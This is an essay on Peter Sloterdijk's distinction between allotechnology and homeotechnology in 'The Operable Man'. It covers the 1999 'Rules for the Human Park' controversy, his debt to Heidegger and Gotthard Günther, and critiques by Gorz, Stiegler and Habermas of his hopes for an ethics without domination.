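# Peter Sloterdijk's distinction between homeotechnology and allotechnology

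## The essay, the 1999 dispute before it, and the ideas it assumes

In his 2000 essay "Der operable Mensch" ("The Operable Man"), the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk divided technology into two kinds, allotechnology and homeotechnology. People use allotechnology to impose outside purposes on materials they treat as raw and inert, and homeotechnology to cooperate with processes and information already at work in things. Sloterdijk classed genetic engineering and information technology as homeotechnology, and he expected them to favour an ethics without domination. He was born in Karlsruhe in 1947, taught philosophy and aesthetics at the city's Hochschule für Gestaltung, a school of art and design, and headed it from 2001 to 2015, according to the Collège de France's *Peter Sloterdijk* (2023).

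Sloterdijk wrote the essay in the months after a public quarrel over another of his texts. Both texts are about what it means that human beings can now alter their own biology.

### The dispute over "Rules for the Human Park"

Sloterdijk gave the lecture "Rules for the Human Park" in 1997 and again in July 1999, at an international conference on philosophy after Heidegger at Schloss Elmau in Bavaria. He framed it as an answer to the "Letter on Humanism" (1946) by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose ideas the later essay also assumes. Copies began to circulate among academics soon after the conference, according to Radical Philosophy's *Flirting with fascism*, and two heavily critical articles followed in the national press.

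The lecture, translated into Danish as *Regler for menneskeparken*, discusses humanism before it turns to genetics. Sloterdijk starts from the novelist Jean Paul's remark that books are thicker letters to friends, and defines humanism as a way of making friends at a distance through writing. On this view, reading tames people. Sloterdijk thought this method no longer worked, because nobody can still believe that a mass society holds together the way a circle of readers does. To ask what else tames human beings, he turned to Plato and Nietzsche, who had both described culture as breeding as well as teaching, and he played on the German words for reading (*Lesen*) and selecting (*Auslesen*).

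The sentences that provoked the dispute come next in the lecture. In *Der Garten Eden ist kein Zoo!*, the theologian Johanna Rahner quotes them at length while attacking the lecture. Sloterdijk asked, without answering, whether long-term development will lead to a genetic reform of the traits of the species, whether a future "anthropotechnology" will extend to planning traits explicitly, and whether humanity will move from accepting births as fate to choosing them, with selection before birth. By *anthropotechnics* he means the techniques by which human beings form and change human beings, from schooling and ritual to genetic engineering, and he thought it dangerous that no code yet governed them.

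Thomas Assheuer attacked the lecture in the weekly *Die Zeit* on 2 September 1999, under the headline "The Zarathustra Project". He charged that Sloterdijk wanted an alliance of true philosophers and genetic engineers who would stop debating morals, take practical measures, and begin a genetic revision of the species by selection and breeding. Three weeks later, the philosopher Manfred Frank objected in an open letter that Heidegger and Nietzsche, Sloterdijk's two authorities, both made it impossible to ask for reasons for their basic claims. Other critics called Sloterdijk something close to a fascist. According to van Tuinen (2011), in *Transgenous Philosophy*, Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, was behind the press articles. Van Tuinen, who takes Sloterdijk's side throughout, writes that Habermas sent journalists a letter with instructions for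 critical pieces and at first denied that it existed; the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* then printed a facsimile.

Sloterdijk replied with two open letters in *Die Zeit*. In the one to Habermas, he declared critical theory dead. The one to Assheuer is more useful here because in it he explained that he considered medical improvement for individuals legitimate, but not biopolitics directed at groups.

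The words that Sloterdijk's critics quoted against him do not support the charge that he had proposed a breeding programme. The most damaging phrase, about an elite that someone must breed for the sake of the whole, comes from a conditional sentence in his discussion of Plato's royal shepherd, whom he names a few lines later. Johanna Rahner nevertheless presents it as the final horizon of Sloterdijk's own project. Her other objection, that he never explains who would do the selecting or by what right, is better.

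His defenders mostly appeal to context. Ferreira de Barros, Pavanini and Lemmens (2023), in *Peter Sloterdijk's Philosophy of Technology*, call the allegations unfounded and the references to genetic engineering cursory. Sloterdijk was working on a history of how human beings came to exist, and on this defence he meant that only someone who knows that history can sensibly discuss altering human beings. Van Tuinen goes further. He thinks the critics misread the lecture as a set of moral rules when it was a meditation on what prescriptions are, and that even the plea for a code was ironic. That seems to concede too much, because if the plea was ironic, the lecture has no answer to the worry about who decides.

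Alexander Bogner, writing in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World* in 1999, was unimpressed by both camps. He pointed out that liberal bioethicists had been promoting a modernised eugenics for years, and that the same newspapers had regularly applauded them because they left the decisions to uncoordinated individuals. In his view, Sloterdijk differed from them mainly in his attachment to an older vocabulary of decadence and breeding.

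### Versions and translations

By March 2000 Sloterdijk had a much longer treatment of the same theme, the domestication of human beings. The research blog Aphelis traces its versions. He presented a draft, "Clairière turbulente" ("Turbulent Clearing"), in Olivier Mannoni's French translation at a symposium on cloning held at the Pompidou Center in Paris from 28 to 30 March. The Paris publisher Mille et une nuits published the full text in September as *La domestication de l'être*. The German version, "Die Domestikation des Seins" ("The Domestication of Being"), appeared in the collection *Nicht gerettet* in 2001. Some bibliographies suggest an earlier separate German edition, but Aphelis found no trace of one, so the French book probably came first.

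The distinction between the two kinds of technology appears in the fourth and last chapter. Joel Westerdale and Günter Sautter translated only that chapter, as "The Operable Man", and for years it was the only part of the text available in English. Their version differs in small ways, lacking part of a sentence that the French has and shortening a quotation from Heidegger. A complete English translation followed in 2017 in *Not Saved: Essays after Heidegger*, where the text runs to sixty pages. Readers who knew only "The Operable Man" were missing the three chapters that prepare its conclusion, which contain what argument there is for much that looks like bare assertion in the last chapter.

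### The clearing, and how technology produced it

Heidegger held that human beings differ from other animals because things can appear to them as what they are. He called this openness the *clearing* (*Lichtung*), as in a forest. People find themselves in the clearing without having made or chosen it. He thought modern technology puts this openness at risk. He called the outlook behind that technology *enframing* (*Gestell*), in which everything appears as stock to order and use. As van Tuinen points out, this includes the people who do the ordering, who are themselves the most thoroughly ordered stock.

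Sloterdijk keeps Heidegger's idea of the clearing but gives it a history. Heidegger had treated the clearing as original and inexplicable, and thought biology and anthropology could add nothing to its understanding because those sciences get their foundations from philosophy. Sloterdijk asks how an animal with an environment became a human being with a world. His answer, as Ferreira de Barros and colleagues reconstruct it from several of his books, centers on tools.

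A hominin that throws a stone can deal with an enemy or prey at a distance, and one that has a sharp edge can separate things in a new way. Tools take over the work of organs, which are then free to change. Groups that keep danger away with tools, and later with fires and palisades, live inside a kind of ring where the pressure of natural selection from outside weakens. (Sloterdijk took this idea of insulation from the anthropologist Paul Alsberg, the biologist Hugh Miller and the sociologist Dieter Claessens.) Inside the ring, infants can be born unfinished and complete their development in the group's care, an idea he took from the zoologist Adolf Portmann. A different kind of selection there favours individuals adaptable enough to learn how to use and maintain artificial surroundings. Brains grow and paws turn into hands. Over a very long time, comfort and distance from nature turn an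 animal's wakefulness into the openness to a world that Heidegger had called the clearing.

On this account the human being is a pampered animal. Arnold Gehlen, one of the founders of German philosophical anthropology, had taught nearly the reverse, that humans lack the biological equipment to survive and need culture to make up for it. Sloterdijk argues that technology came first and made this equipment unnecessary, and that the human body lost it as a result. He also changes Heidegger's *Gestell* into *Gehäuse* ("enhousing" in English), arguing that technology housed the creatures that used it before it became a way of ordering things as stock.

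Because humans are so plastic, they are open to many stimuli and need training to cope with them. Sloterdijk uses "anthropotechnics" in the narrower sense for repeated practices that shape an individual within one life. He distinguishes these from "anthropogenetic technics", the insulation and distancing that produced the species over many generations. The two processes reinforce each other, since training produces people who can maintain the artificial environment, and that environment favours the offspring who respond best to training. In a passage quoted by the Italian magazine Doppiozero, Sloterdijk calls it a simple theorem of historical anthropology that "man" is a product from head to foot, and that one can understand this product only by following how it was produced. He later broadened the term further. Roney and Rossi (2021) describe a "general ascetology", a study of all the exercises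 by which people have tried to get beyond their existing condition.

Sloterdijk himself called his account of human origins a "fantastical reconstruction", which is a fair description. Evidence can bear on parts of it, such as whether tool use came before the enlargement of the brain, but no fossil could count for or against the last step, from a plastic brain to the openness of Being. A follower of Heidegger can reply that Sloterdijk has explained how a clever animal arose and then called the result a clearing.

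### Why self-alteration is nothing alien

Jean-Paul Sartre had written that we are on a plane where there is principally man. Heidegger replaced "man" with "Being", and Sloterdijk corrects them both by replacing it with "technology". He then argues that if technology brought human beings out of the prehuman, it is neither foreign to them nor perverse to go on changing themselves by technical means, including genetic engineering. Quotations tend to omit his condition that the interventions must rest on enough insight into the biological and social nature of human beings to succeed as joint productions with what evolution has made possible.

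This argument works well against the humanist who thinks that technology estranges people from a nature they had before it, because if Sloterdijk is right about origins, there was no such nature. It is much weaker against anyone else. The first toolmakers did not plan to change their descendants, whereas a geneticist who edits an embryo does. The age of a practice also does not make it good. If it did, Sloterdijk's own distinction between medicine for individuals and biopolitics for groups would have no point.

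The theologian Magnus Striet, whom Johanna Rahner quotes, objects on other grounds. He argues that planning a person's character treats traits as attributes of an object, when they are the expression of a free subject. In his view, traits can be influenced, but engineering them abolishes the person's freedom. This argument has some force against designing temperaments but hardly any against removing a hereditary disease. Habermas later made a fuller case against genetic enhancement.

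### Karl Rahner's "operable" human

The word "operable" in the essay's title has a Catholic source. Karl Rahner, a German Jesuit and one of the most influential theologians of the twentieth century, published "Experiment Mensch" ("The Experiment with Man"), on the self-manipulation of human beings, in 1966. Sloterdijk cites him in the last chapter for the idea that the human being must want to be operable, or open to deliberate technical intervention. Mieth (2012), first published in 2004, borrows the phrase *Der operable Mensch* as the title of an article on Rahner's contribution. Giustozzi (2023), in *Karl Rahner (1966): Experiment Mensch*, traces the debate among German-speaking theologians over whether Sloterdijk had interpreted Rahner correctly.

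Rahner held that people freely decide what they finally become, and that in this sense they have always created themselves. In the 1960s there was a new possibility that they might soon also do so within history, by using technology on their own bodies. He concluded that Christians have no theological reason to reject genetic manipulation before considering the particular case. He did not go through the technologies one by one because, as Thweatt-Bates (2021) points out, he was outlining a theological position rather than judging practical cases.

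In a second essay, from 1968, Rahner took up a particular case and was stricter. He rejected artificial insemination with sperm from a third party, on the principle that nobody should fundamentally separate procreation from marital intercourse, and he appealed to what he called a moral instinct of faith. Sloterdijk could easily borrow from the first essay, but he could not use the limits in the second because they depend on the faith, and in "The Operable Man" he looks for a restraint on human self-alteration in the way the new technologies work.

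## How the essay derives two kinds of technology from the concept of information

Sloterdijk reaches the distinction through logic. He thinks that Western philosophers misunderstood technology for more than two thousand years because they divided everything into minds and things, and that the concept of information makes this division untenable. Without the division, he argues, people can no longer picture technology as a master's power over raw material.

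### Two logical values and one value of being

The sorting depends on two old assumptions. *Monovalent ontology* is the view that being has only one value: what is, is, and what is not, is not. Sloterdijk calls it Parmenidean, after the Greek philosopher Parmenides. *Bivalent logic* allows a statement only two values, true and false.

Sloterdijk took his explanation of why these assumptions divide the world into mind and matter from Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher and logician who worked in the United States on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In Günther's account, the division arises because the logic has one more value than the ontology. "True" corresponds to what is, but "false" corresponds to nothing in the world, so the only place left for it is the thinker, who can deny things, make mistakes and imagine what is not there. Everything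 real then belongs to the object, and all reflection to the subject. The same division separates spirit from matter, freedom from mechanism and, most importantly for technology, a master who has purposes from a material that has none.

Sloterdijk objects that most of what people make fits on neither side. Lucci (2012), in *Il concetto di tecnica nel pensiero di Peter Sloterdijk*, quotes his list of tools, signs, works of art, laws, customs, books and machines. Each is a hybrid with a mental and a material component, and asking which of the two it "really" is leads to a crude reduction. A book, for instance, is more than paper and ink, since two copies in different typefaces are the same book. It is not a thought in somebody's head either, because it still exists when nobody is reading it.

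According to Lucci, Sloterdijk credits Hegel alone among the great philosophers with having seen this. Hegel's term *objective spirit* covers laws, customs and institutions, which are products of thinking that exist outside any individual mind. In a passage that Aphelis reproduces, Sloterdijk turns objective spirit into the principle of information, a "third value" between thoughts and things. Someone puts thought into matter, and it stays there for others to find and develop. Sloterdijk believed that intelligent machines would eventually force people to recognise this. He also extended the principle to nature, and took the sentence "there are genes" as a sign that it had arrived there.

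### Does information need a third logical value?

Sloterdijk describes machines and other artefacts as existing negations of the state their material was in before somebody gave it form. A recorded tape, for example, is no longer blank, and this is a fact about the tape as well as a judgement about it. The negation exists in the world, and monovalent ontology cannot account for it. He concludes that one needs an ontology with at least two values and a logic with three, and that the statement "there is information" is equivalent to this claim.

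The part about logic does not follow. Hybrids show that mind and matter are not the only things there are, but bivalence concerns statements and does not imply that everything is either mental or material. "This disk holds a copy of the novel" is true or false in the ordinary way, whatever kind of thing a novel is. Gottlob Frege, the main founder of modern two-valued logic, held that thoughts belong to a "third realm", distinct from both physical things and the ideas in people's heads, and he saw no conflict between the two doctrines. The tape does not help Sloterdijk much either, because "the tape is not blank" is a true negative statement, which classical logic allows.

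Günther had a better reply available than the one Sloterdijk gives. In his later work, the third value rejects a pair of alternatives as a whole, rather than being a value halfway between true and false. Someone asked whether a computer program is mind or matter can pick one or use the third value to refuse the choice. Each standpoint keeps its own two-valued logic, and the extra values mark shifts from one standpoint to another. This is coherent and may be useful for describing observers who observe each other, but anyone can already refuse a bad choice in ordinary logic by answering "neither".

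Sloterdijk is left with the ontological claim that a list of what exists has to include form embodied in matter. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues say nearly the same when they describe technology, on Sloterdijk's view, as an irreducible third between mind or form and matter or substance. This claim is enough for the rest of his derivation. Without the third value, he mainly loses a grand history in which bivalent logic is to blame for a great deal. Lucci reports that Sloterdijk took the approaching ecological catastrophes as proof that two-valued thinking is inadequate. That inference is hard to accept, since philosophers had been using two values for two millennia before industry began to warm the climate.

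Sloterdijk also used the division into mind and matter to explain why people find biotechnology horrifying. Those who think of the self as a mind facing a world of things will see genetic engineering as the self becoming nothing but a thing. He dismissed this view as a hysterical illusion, and hostility to technology in general as a product of the decay of metaphysics. He may be right about some of the people who feel this hostility, but a critic can accept that genes are neither mind nor mere matter and still want to know who will edit them.

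### Whether genes, computers and works of art carry the same thing

The derivation also assumes that "information" means one thing throughout, and there are at least three candidates.

The most exact is the measure that the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a source emits symbol *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the average information per symbol is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

in bits. A fair coin toss yields one bit. A position in a strand of DNA yields two if the four bases are equally likely. The measure ignores meaning and use, so a random string of bases scores at least as high as a working gene of the same length. It also applies to the grain of a plank and the layers in a rock. In Shannon's sense there has never been any uninformed matter, and the sculptor's marble is no rawer than the geneticist's cell. Sloterdijk cannot mean this, or the new technologies would have nothing special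 about them.

Sloterdijk says that by "information" he means thought that has entered matter. That fits books, machines and works of art well, but not genes, because nobody thought of them. Another meaning, instructions that some mechanism carries out, fits genes and software but not paintings. Even for genes it is controversial. Temperature and the chemistry of the egg also shape a developing organism, and some philosophers of biology deny that DNA instructs development in any sense that these factors do not. The least disputed claim is the narrow one that a stretch of DNA specifies the order of amino acids in a protein.

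A defender can still reply that all these cases have three features in common: the arrangement matters more than its material, it could be copied into other material, and it has effects because a reader, processor or cell uses it. For genes, natural selection can take the place of an author, since a sequence exists because earlier copies of it did something useful. This reply seems good enough to distinguish a cell from a lump of iron ore, as Sloterdijk needs to do. But it also puts seeds, yeast and livestock in the same category as the cell, and people worked with those long before anyone had a concept of information.

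### The two definitions

Ferreira de Barros and colleagues quote Sloterdijk as writing that, in the traditional concept of matter, matter "will only be used heteronomously", that is, for purposes that come from somewhere else. He calls technology that treats things this way *allotechnology* (from the Greek *allos*, "other") and says that it puts the world of things into a condition of "ontological slavery". In his view, raw material exists only where "raw subjects", people who think of themselves as masters, apply raw techniques to it.

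*Homeotechnology* (from *homoios*, "like") is Sloterdijk's name for the technology he saw emerging with intelligent machines. It deals with information that really exists in things and succeeds only by not doing violence to them. By its nature, he writes, it can aim only at what the "things themselves" are or can become. Its practitioners consider the character of materials and use them for what they are suited to, so the materials are no longer raw. In a later essay on the Anthropocene, he renamed the older technology "heterotechnics" and described it as both violating and outwitting nature. Homeotechnics, by contrast, imitates nature and follows natural principles of production in artificial settings.

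Sloterdijk gives few examples of homeotechnology. He says that homeotechnical thinking had so far appeared under the names of ecology and the science of complexity, and he mentions advanced biotechnicians and "nootechnicians", who work on intelligence as others work on living matter. He also approves of scientists who speak of a "dialogue with nature", as long as the phrase replaces the usual idea of a war with nature. Lucci complains that Sloterdijk never says exactly which practices are homeotechnologies. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic, admit that the concept risks remaining vague and too optimistic.

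The vagueness hides a gap in the argument. If matter does carry information, a technician who wants results should pay attention to it, but it does not follow that the technician can want only what the thing itself is or can become. A codebreaker, for example, studies the information in an enemy's messages closely in order to defeat the enemy.

### Allotechnology and Heidegger's enframing

Allotechnology looks much like a new name for Heidegger's enframing. Lucci makes nearly the same point, saying that Sloterdijk uses "allotechnology" for what Heidegger calls "technology." Neither Heidegger nor Sloterdijk thought that technology had to treat everything as stock.

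Heidegger hoped to recover *poiesis*, an older kind of making that brings things forth without forcing them, while Sloterdijk expected help from the newest technologies. Lemmens and Hui (2017), in *Reframing the Technosphere*, point out that Heidegger wanted to turn away from our technical relation to things towards a supposedly more original one, whereas Sloterdijk wanted a change within that relation because he thought human beings had never had any other.

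Heidegger and Sloterdijk also date the problem differently. Heidegger's enframing belongs to modern technology. He contrasted it with the old windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, and with the peasant who entrusts seed to the soil. Sloterdijk's allotechnology includes nearly all technology from the beginning, so the smith's hammer and the hydroelectric dam are in the same class. This makes his history much less nostalgic than Heidegger's, and also less discriminating.

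Heidegger and Sloterdijk disagree most deeply about information. Heidegger thought that cybernetics completed the metaphysics he wanted to escape, while Sloterdijk thought that it provided the way out. Lucci quotes a passage in which Heidegger calls the human being the most important raw material and expects that chemical research will one day make it possible to build factories for producing human material. A follower of Heidegger would say that a genome people can read, store and edit on a screen is the most orderable stock there has ever been. Sloterdijk could answer that stock in Heidegger's sense has no character of its own, whereas a genome works only because of its particular arrangement. The follower of Heidegger has the stronger argument, because enframing describes how things appear to those who order them about, and a genome can appear to them as stock however detailed their record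 of it is.

### Whose mechanisms, whose purposes, and who is in charge

Sloterdijk and his interpreters use three different criteria for telling the two technologies apart, usually without separating them.

Lemmens and Hui define allotechnologies as resting on principles and mechanisms that nature does not contain, and homeotechnologies as cooperating with those already operating in it. Taken literally, this definition means that there are no allotechnologies. A steam engine runs on the expansion of gases, and even nuclear fission occurred naturally in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. The criterion is more useful if it concerns mechanisms already at work in the particular thing the technician is handling.

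Ferreira de Barros and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of technology by purpose. In their account, allotechnology imposes extrinsic goals on natural substances and processes, while homeotechnology works with them according to their intrinsic potentials.

The third criterion is domination. Sloterdijk introduces homeotechnology as a "non-domineering form of operativity", and his ethical conclusion depends on that description. Lemmens and Hui say that cooperation with natural mechanisms makes non-domination possible, which at least distinguishes cooperation from non-domination.

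By the criterion of mechanisms, making human insulin in bacteria is a very pure case of homeotechnology, though the example is not Sloterdijk's. Many people with diabetes need injections of insulin, a hormone that regulates blood sugar. To make it, engineers build a stretch of DNA that codes for the human protein, insert it into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cell's own enzymes copy the new DNA into RNA, and its ribosomes assemble the protein by joining amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. This works because bacteria and humans use nearly the same genetic code.

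Judged by purposes, making human insulin in bacteria is allotechnology, because a bacterium has no bloodstream and no use for insulin. It also tends to break down short foreign proteins, so when scientists first made human insulin this way in 1978, they attached each of the hormone's two chains to a large bacterial protein that the cell would tolerate. They then cut the chains free and joined them chemically. Sloterdijk's later phrase about outwitting nature describes this rather well. In a sense, making insulin is one of the things the cell "can become", as a defender might say, but marble can become a statue in the same sense, and if that counts as an intrinsic potential, then nothing is allotechnology.

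The criterion of domination gives the least clear result. The engineers control the cells totally, deciding what they eat, when they start producing and when they die. One can reasonably argue that a bacterium cannot be dominated because it has no wishes to override, but iron ore has no wishes either, so the charge of "ontological slavery" against the older technology would also have to be dropped.

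Sloterdijk partly answers this. He concedes that people can apply homeotechnology as selfishly as any conventional technology, and claims only that even then it must rely on "co-intelligent" and "co-informative" strategies, which make it more like cooperation than mastery. This is true of the procedure in the insulin case. The engineers have to write in the cell's code and keep the cell alive, and force could not replace the knowledge this requires. His position is therefore defensible if it rests on mechanisms alone. But then he cannot infer anything about purposes or domination from the same fact, and he does so when he defines homeotechnology in terms of what the things themselves are or can become.

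The choice of criterion matters most when the material is human. Lucci finds it extremely difficult to distinguish homeotechnology from genetic anthropotechnics, and proposes to separate them by defining cooperation with natures to exclude direct intervention in human beings. This would make the concept easier to defend, but editing an embryo uses the cell's own machinery just as insulin production does. Sloterdijk never makes this separation, as Lucci acknowledges, and could hardly have made it in an essay called "The Operable Man".

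### A difference of kind, of degree or of period

The derivation should yield a difference in kind between raw matter and matter that carries information. Many readers have instead taken the distinction as one between historical eras. P2P Foundation's *Peter Sloterdijk on Allotechnologies vs Homeotechnologies* summarises a version that the social philosopher André Gorz drew from Sloterdijk. In this version, people in the "era of matter" had to violate nature to get anything from it, whereas people in the "informational era" can cooperate with matter because they know it contains information with a potential of its own.

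Sloterdijk's chronology does not fit the history of technology very well. Lucci counts farming and animal husbandry as early homeotechnologies, and brewing, baking, grafting and vaccination could equally be included. Vaccination, which Edward Jenner was practising in 1796, is arguably a better example than anything in modern biotechnology, since it uses the body's own defences for the body's own benefit. Computers are also hard to classify. To make a chip, manufacturers refine silicon until almost nothing of the original mineral is left, then etch into it a pattern unrelated to anything silicon does elsewhere. They do exploit silicon's electrical properties, but a smith also exploits the properties of iron. Chipmaking is a clear case of imposing a foreign form on a purified material, yet Sloterdijk classes the information technology that depends on it as homeotechnology.

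People who wanted to master nature also did not think they could ignore the character of things. Francis Bacon, whom critics of modern science often blame for the ideal of dominating nature, wrote in 1620 that one conquers nature only by obeying it. A carpenter who planes along the grain also obeys nature in this sense.

The remaining reading, that the distinction is one of degree, seems the most accurate. Techniques differ in how much of the result comes from organisation already present in the material and how much the maker has to supply. Smelting is near one end of this scale, and raising sheep is near the other. Engineered bacteria are in between, because the cell provides nearly all the machinery but the decisive instruction comes from outside. This scale is useful for comparing techniques, but it does not support Sloterdijk's claim that a new form of technology is arriving.

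The best reply on Sloterdijk's behalf is that people cooperated with nature long before they understood how that cooperation works. Farmers selected animals for thousands of years without knowing how heredity works, and geneticists can now work deliberately with its mechanism. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues give this reply some support by arguing that technology, for Sloterdijk, has no fixed essence and changes along with the human beings who depend on it. The historical change is then real, but it is a change in what people know, and better knowledge of a mechanism also makes it easier to use the mechanism for ends foreign to it. A breeder in 1800 had to choose among the variants that animals happened to produce, while a genetic engineer can write one that no animal would have produced.

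## From cooperative technology to an ethics without domination

Sloterdijk ends "The Operable Man" by predicting that people who work with genes and information will find domination harder to practise and will in time give it up. He does not set out his reasons in order. Dubouclez, in *What is the Difference between a School and a Cloud?*, quotes most of the relevant passages, and together they make roughly this argument:

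1. Genetic and information technologies work only if people understand what they are working on and cooperate with it. Sloterdijk states this as a fact. Homeotechnology, he writes, "has the character of cooperation rather than that of domination".
2. Working in this way changes people. He states this as a fact too, in the present tense: the advanced technologies "groom a refined, cooperative subject".
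3. In a densely networked world, domination defeats itself. This is partly an observation and partly a forecast. Networks no longer respond well to "domineering inputs", he says, and crude masters will hardly be able to control the finest materials.
4. An ethics of relations without enemies or masters therefore becomes possible, and suits the people and the world that the new technologies have produced. He presents this as something the technologies could open up, so it is closer to a hope.

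Sloterdijk expects what remained of domination after the abolition of slavery in the nineteenth century to dissolve in the twenty-first or twenty-second century, though with fierce conflict.

Calling the result a new ethics is slightly misleading. According to van Tuinen, Sloterdijk told the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* in May 2000 that one should discuss ontology and logic before ethics, and that ethical norms don't change. He is therefore unlikely to have meant that biotechnology would supply new values. A more sensible reading is that the norm against domination stays the same, while new technologies make it easier to keep and give people more to lose by breaking it. On this reading, he is making a causal argument, which evidence can support or undermine.

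### Do the steps hold?

Sloterdijk offers very little support for the claim that homeotechnology makes people cooperative. A geneticist has to be patient with cells, but someone can be patient with a material and hold almost any attitude to other people. Human beings are also the most refined material, in his sense, yet masters ruled them for thousands of years.

Sloterdijk could draw support here from the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea, who argued in 1984 that threats were good at getting heavy effort out of enslaved people but bad at getting careful work, so owners who needed skilled craftsmen tended to use rewards, including the prospect of freedom. The need for careful work does seem to soften the methods of domination, but the craftsmen who worked for rewards were still enslaved.

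Even if working in a laboratory does refine people, most people never work in one. They encounter gene technology as patients and information technology as customers. In *You Must Change Your Life* (2009), Sloterdijk describes modern people as increasingly relying on the competence of others to act on themselves, and he calls passive media consumption "negative training".

His claim about networks is easier to test. In the interconnected world, he writes, "only that which also benefits countless others can successfully spread". In May 2000, between his Paris draft and the published book, the ILOVEYOU worm reached millions of computers within days. When somebody opened the e-mail attachment that carried it, the worm overwrote files and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It spread through existing software and friendships, and benefited none of the people who passed it on.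 Sloterdijk could answer that he meant the long run, and that worms eventually stop spreading. But a search engine or a social network lasts because it is useful to countless people, and that usefulness gives its owner power over them.

Sylla's *Traços fundamentais do pensamento de Sloterdijk sobre a técnica/tecnologia* draws mainly on the *Spheres* trilogy to reconstruct a different reason for thinking that domination defeats itself. People build protected spaces, and because anything outside is a potential threat, they naturally try to control the outside as well. But protection can never be complete, and the harder people try to make it so, the closer they come to destroying the space they wanted to protect.

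This is a better argument, because it does not require networks to be benign. It also creates a new problem for Sloterdijk, because a new technology will probably not remove the urge to control if that urge comes from being born helpless into a threatening world rather than from two-valued logic. Sylla treats this traumatic side of the search for protection as a counterpoint to the "optimistic" notion of homeotechnology.

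### Sloterdijk's own reservations

Sloterdijk conceded that people can use homeotechnology selfishly, and he expected old habits of mastery to persist in the new technologies. He thought reactionary masters might even ally with mass resentment in a new kind of fascism, though he expected it to fail. He also worried about economic competition over knowledge. Dubouclez highlights two of his phrases for this danger, "cognitive war" and the "de-democratization of knowledge".

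The race to sequence the human genome was the obvious example at the time. Craig Venter's company Celera competed with publicly funded laboratories, and the two sides jointly announced their drafts in June 2000. Sloterdijk later had a public conversation with Venter in Lyon, which he discusses in Logos' *Animal Rights, Gene Technology, And Human Breeding*. He says he saw a "hyper-ideology for the networked world" taking shape, in which illusions about the stock market merged with illusions about biology. He had wanted to present Venter as a proponent of this movement, but Venter declined.

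By 2015 Sloterdijk had become gloomier about networks. He told The WorldPost that the Cold War had returned as a "war of clouds" between rival information systems, and that the "demons of propaganda" were back in digital form. His remedy was a renewed idea of enlightenment. This pessimism is hard to reconcile with his claim in 2000 that dense networks respond badly to domineering inputs.

Sloterdijk had earlier put the steps in a different order. In *Infinite Mobilization* (1989) he asked whether a gentler, "poetic" technology was possible. As Ferreira de Barros and colleagues explain, such a technology would have required modern subjects first to give up some of their urge to set everything in motion. In 2000 he expected the technology itself to bring about much of this change. Given what he concedes about habit and competition, the earlier order seems more realistic.

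### Gorz and Stiegler: the same technology, different uses

André Gorz thought that people had acquired the new knowledge without the new outlook. According to Michel Bauwens's notes on Gorz's book *L'Immatériel* (2003), published by the P2P Foundation, a switch to homeotechnology was possible but "techno-scientific mentalities" had not changed. Gorz blamed science as well as capitalism. He thought capital and science were allies with separate logics, and that the ultimate aim of science was full liberation from human and natural limits. If he was right, a fairer economy alone would not bring about the change Sloterdijk expected.

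Sloterdijk can reply that he allowed a century or two for the change, and that Gorz was writing only three years later. Still, one would like to see some sign of the change before then.

Gorz also refers to the social critic Ivan Illich's distinction between tools that leave their users free and tools that program them. Sloterdijk's distinction concerns how a technology treats its material, so it can miss what the technology does to its users. For example, a phone app may handle data with finesse and still program its user.

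The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who debated Sloterdijk in Nijmegen in 2016, held that every technology is a *pharmakon*, Plato's word for something that is both poison and remedy. Lemmens and Hui describe how he applied this to industrial history. Factories first took over the skills of artisans. Marketing then adapted desires to what industry produced, and people lost much of their knowledge of how to live. Digital networks now capture attention and direct it towards consumption. Stiegler called this loss of knowledge "proletarianization", and his account is nearly the reverse of Sloterdijk's claim that information technology refines people. He still wanted to keep the networks, and proposed rebuilding the internet as a "hermeneutic web" in which people would recover knowledge and skills that automated systems had taken from them.

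Ny Tid notes how much weight Sloterdijk gives to the dangers of technology, such as the atomic bomb, a domesticated fire that has gone wild. His argument only requires homeotechnology to be harder to misuse than older technologies, not harmless. This may well be true of particular techniques, since it is difficult to think of a crude use for a gene therapy that replaces one faulty gene. But it is not true of gene technology as a whole, because someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous has to understand it just as well as someone who wants to make a vaccine.

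### Habermas on the child who cannot answer

Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) raises a serious objection to Sloterdijk's forecast, though the book is not about homeotechnology. Habermas argues that people can see themselves as authors of their own lives only if nobody else has designed the nature they start from. Parents also shape their children, but mostly through talk and example, which an adolescent can dispute, reinterpret or reject. A child cannot argue with a genetic programme in this way, because the designer made a one-sided decision before there was anyone to consult, and the child can never exchange places with the designer.

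Habermas thinks this would also damage relations between adults, because they treat each other as equals on the assumption that nobody is another person's product. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, where one may presume that the future person would agree.

The objection exposes a shift in Sloterdijk's argument from how technicians treat their material to how people treat each other. A technician who edits an embryo may cooperate perfectly with the cell, but we cannot infer from this anything about the technician's power over the child.

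Sloterdijk in effect replies to this in the interview with Logos. He is somewhat attracted to the idea of a "right to be conceived and not made", but suspects that it means giving in to whatever nature happens to produce. He prefers to speak of guardianship, a binding responsibility for those who cannot assert themselves, including the unborn. Protection increases in stages. The parents have wide discretion over a fertilised egg and less over an implanted embryo, and from about the middle of pregnancy there is a human being whose rights nobody may deny. On this view, preventing the most severe hereditary diseases is "an expression of responsibility". Sloterdijk admits that there would be reason to worry if people could produce complex traits at will, but he calls this a fable for the foreseeable future.

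He and Habermas therefore largely agree on severe disease. The idea of guardianship supports Habermas's position more on enhancement, because a guardian has to act for the ward's benefit, and a ward who grows up can usually demand an explanation and undo some of the guardian's decisions.

A better reply is that parents already make choices that a child can neither answer nor reverse, such as which language it learns first, and that a person with an engineered talent for music can still refuse to play. These points weaken the claim that genetic design destroys a person's authorship of their own life. But they don't remove the imbalance of power, which is what matters for an ethics without domination.

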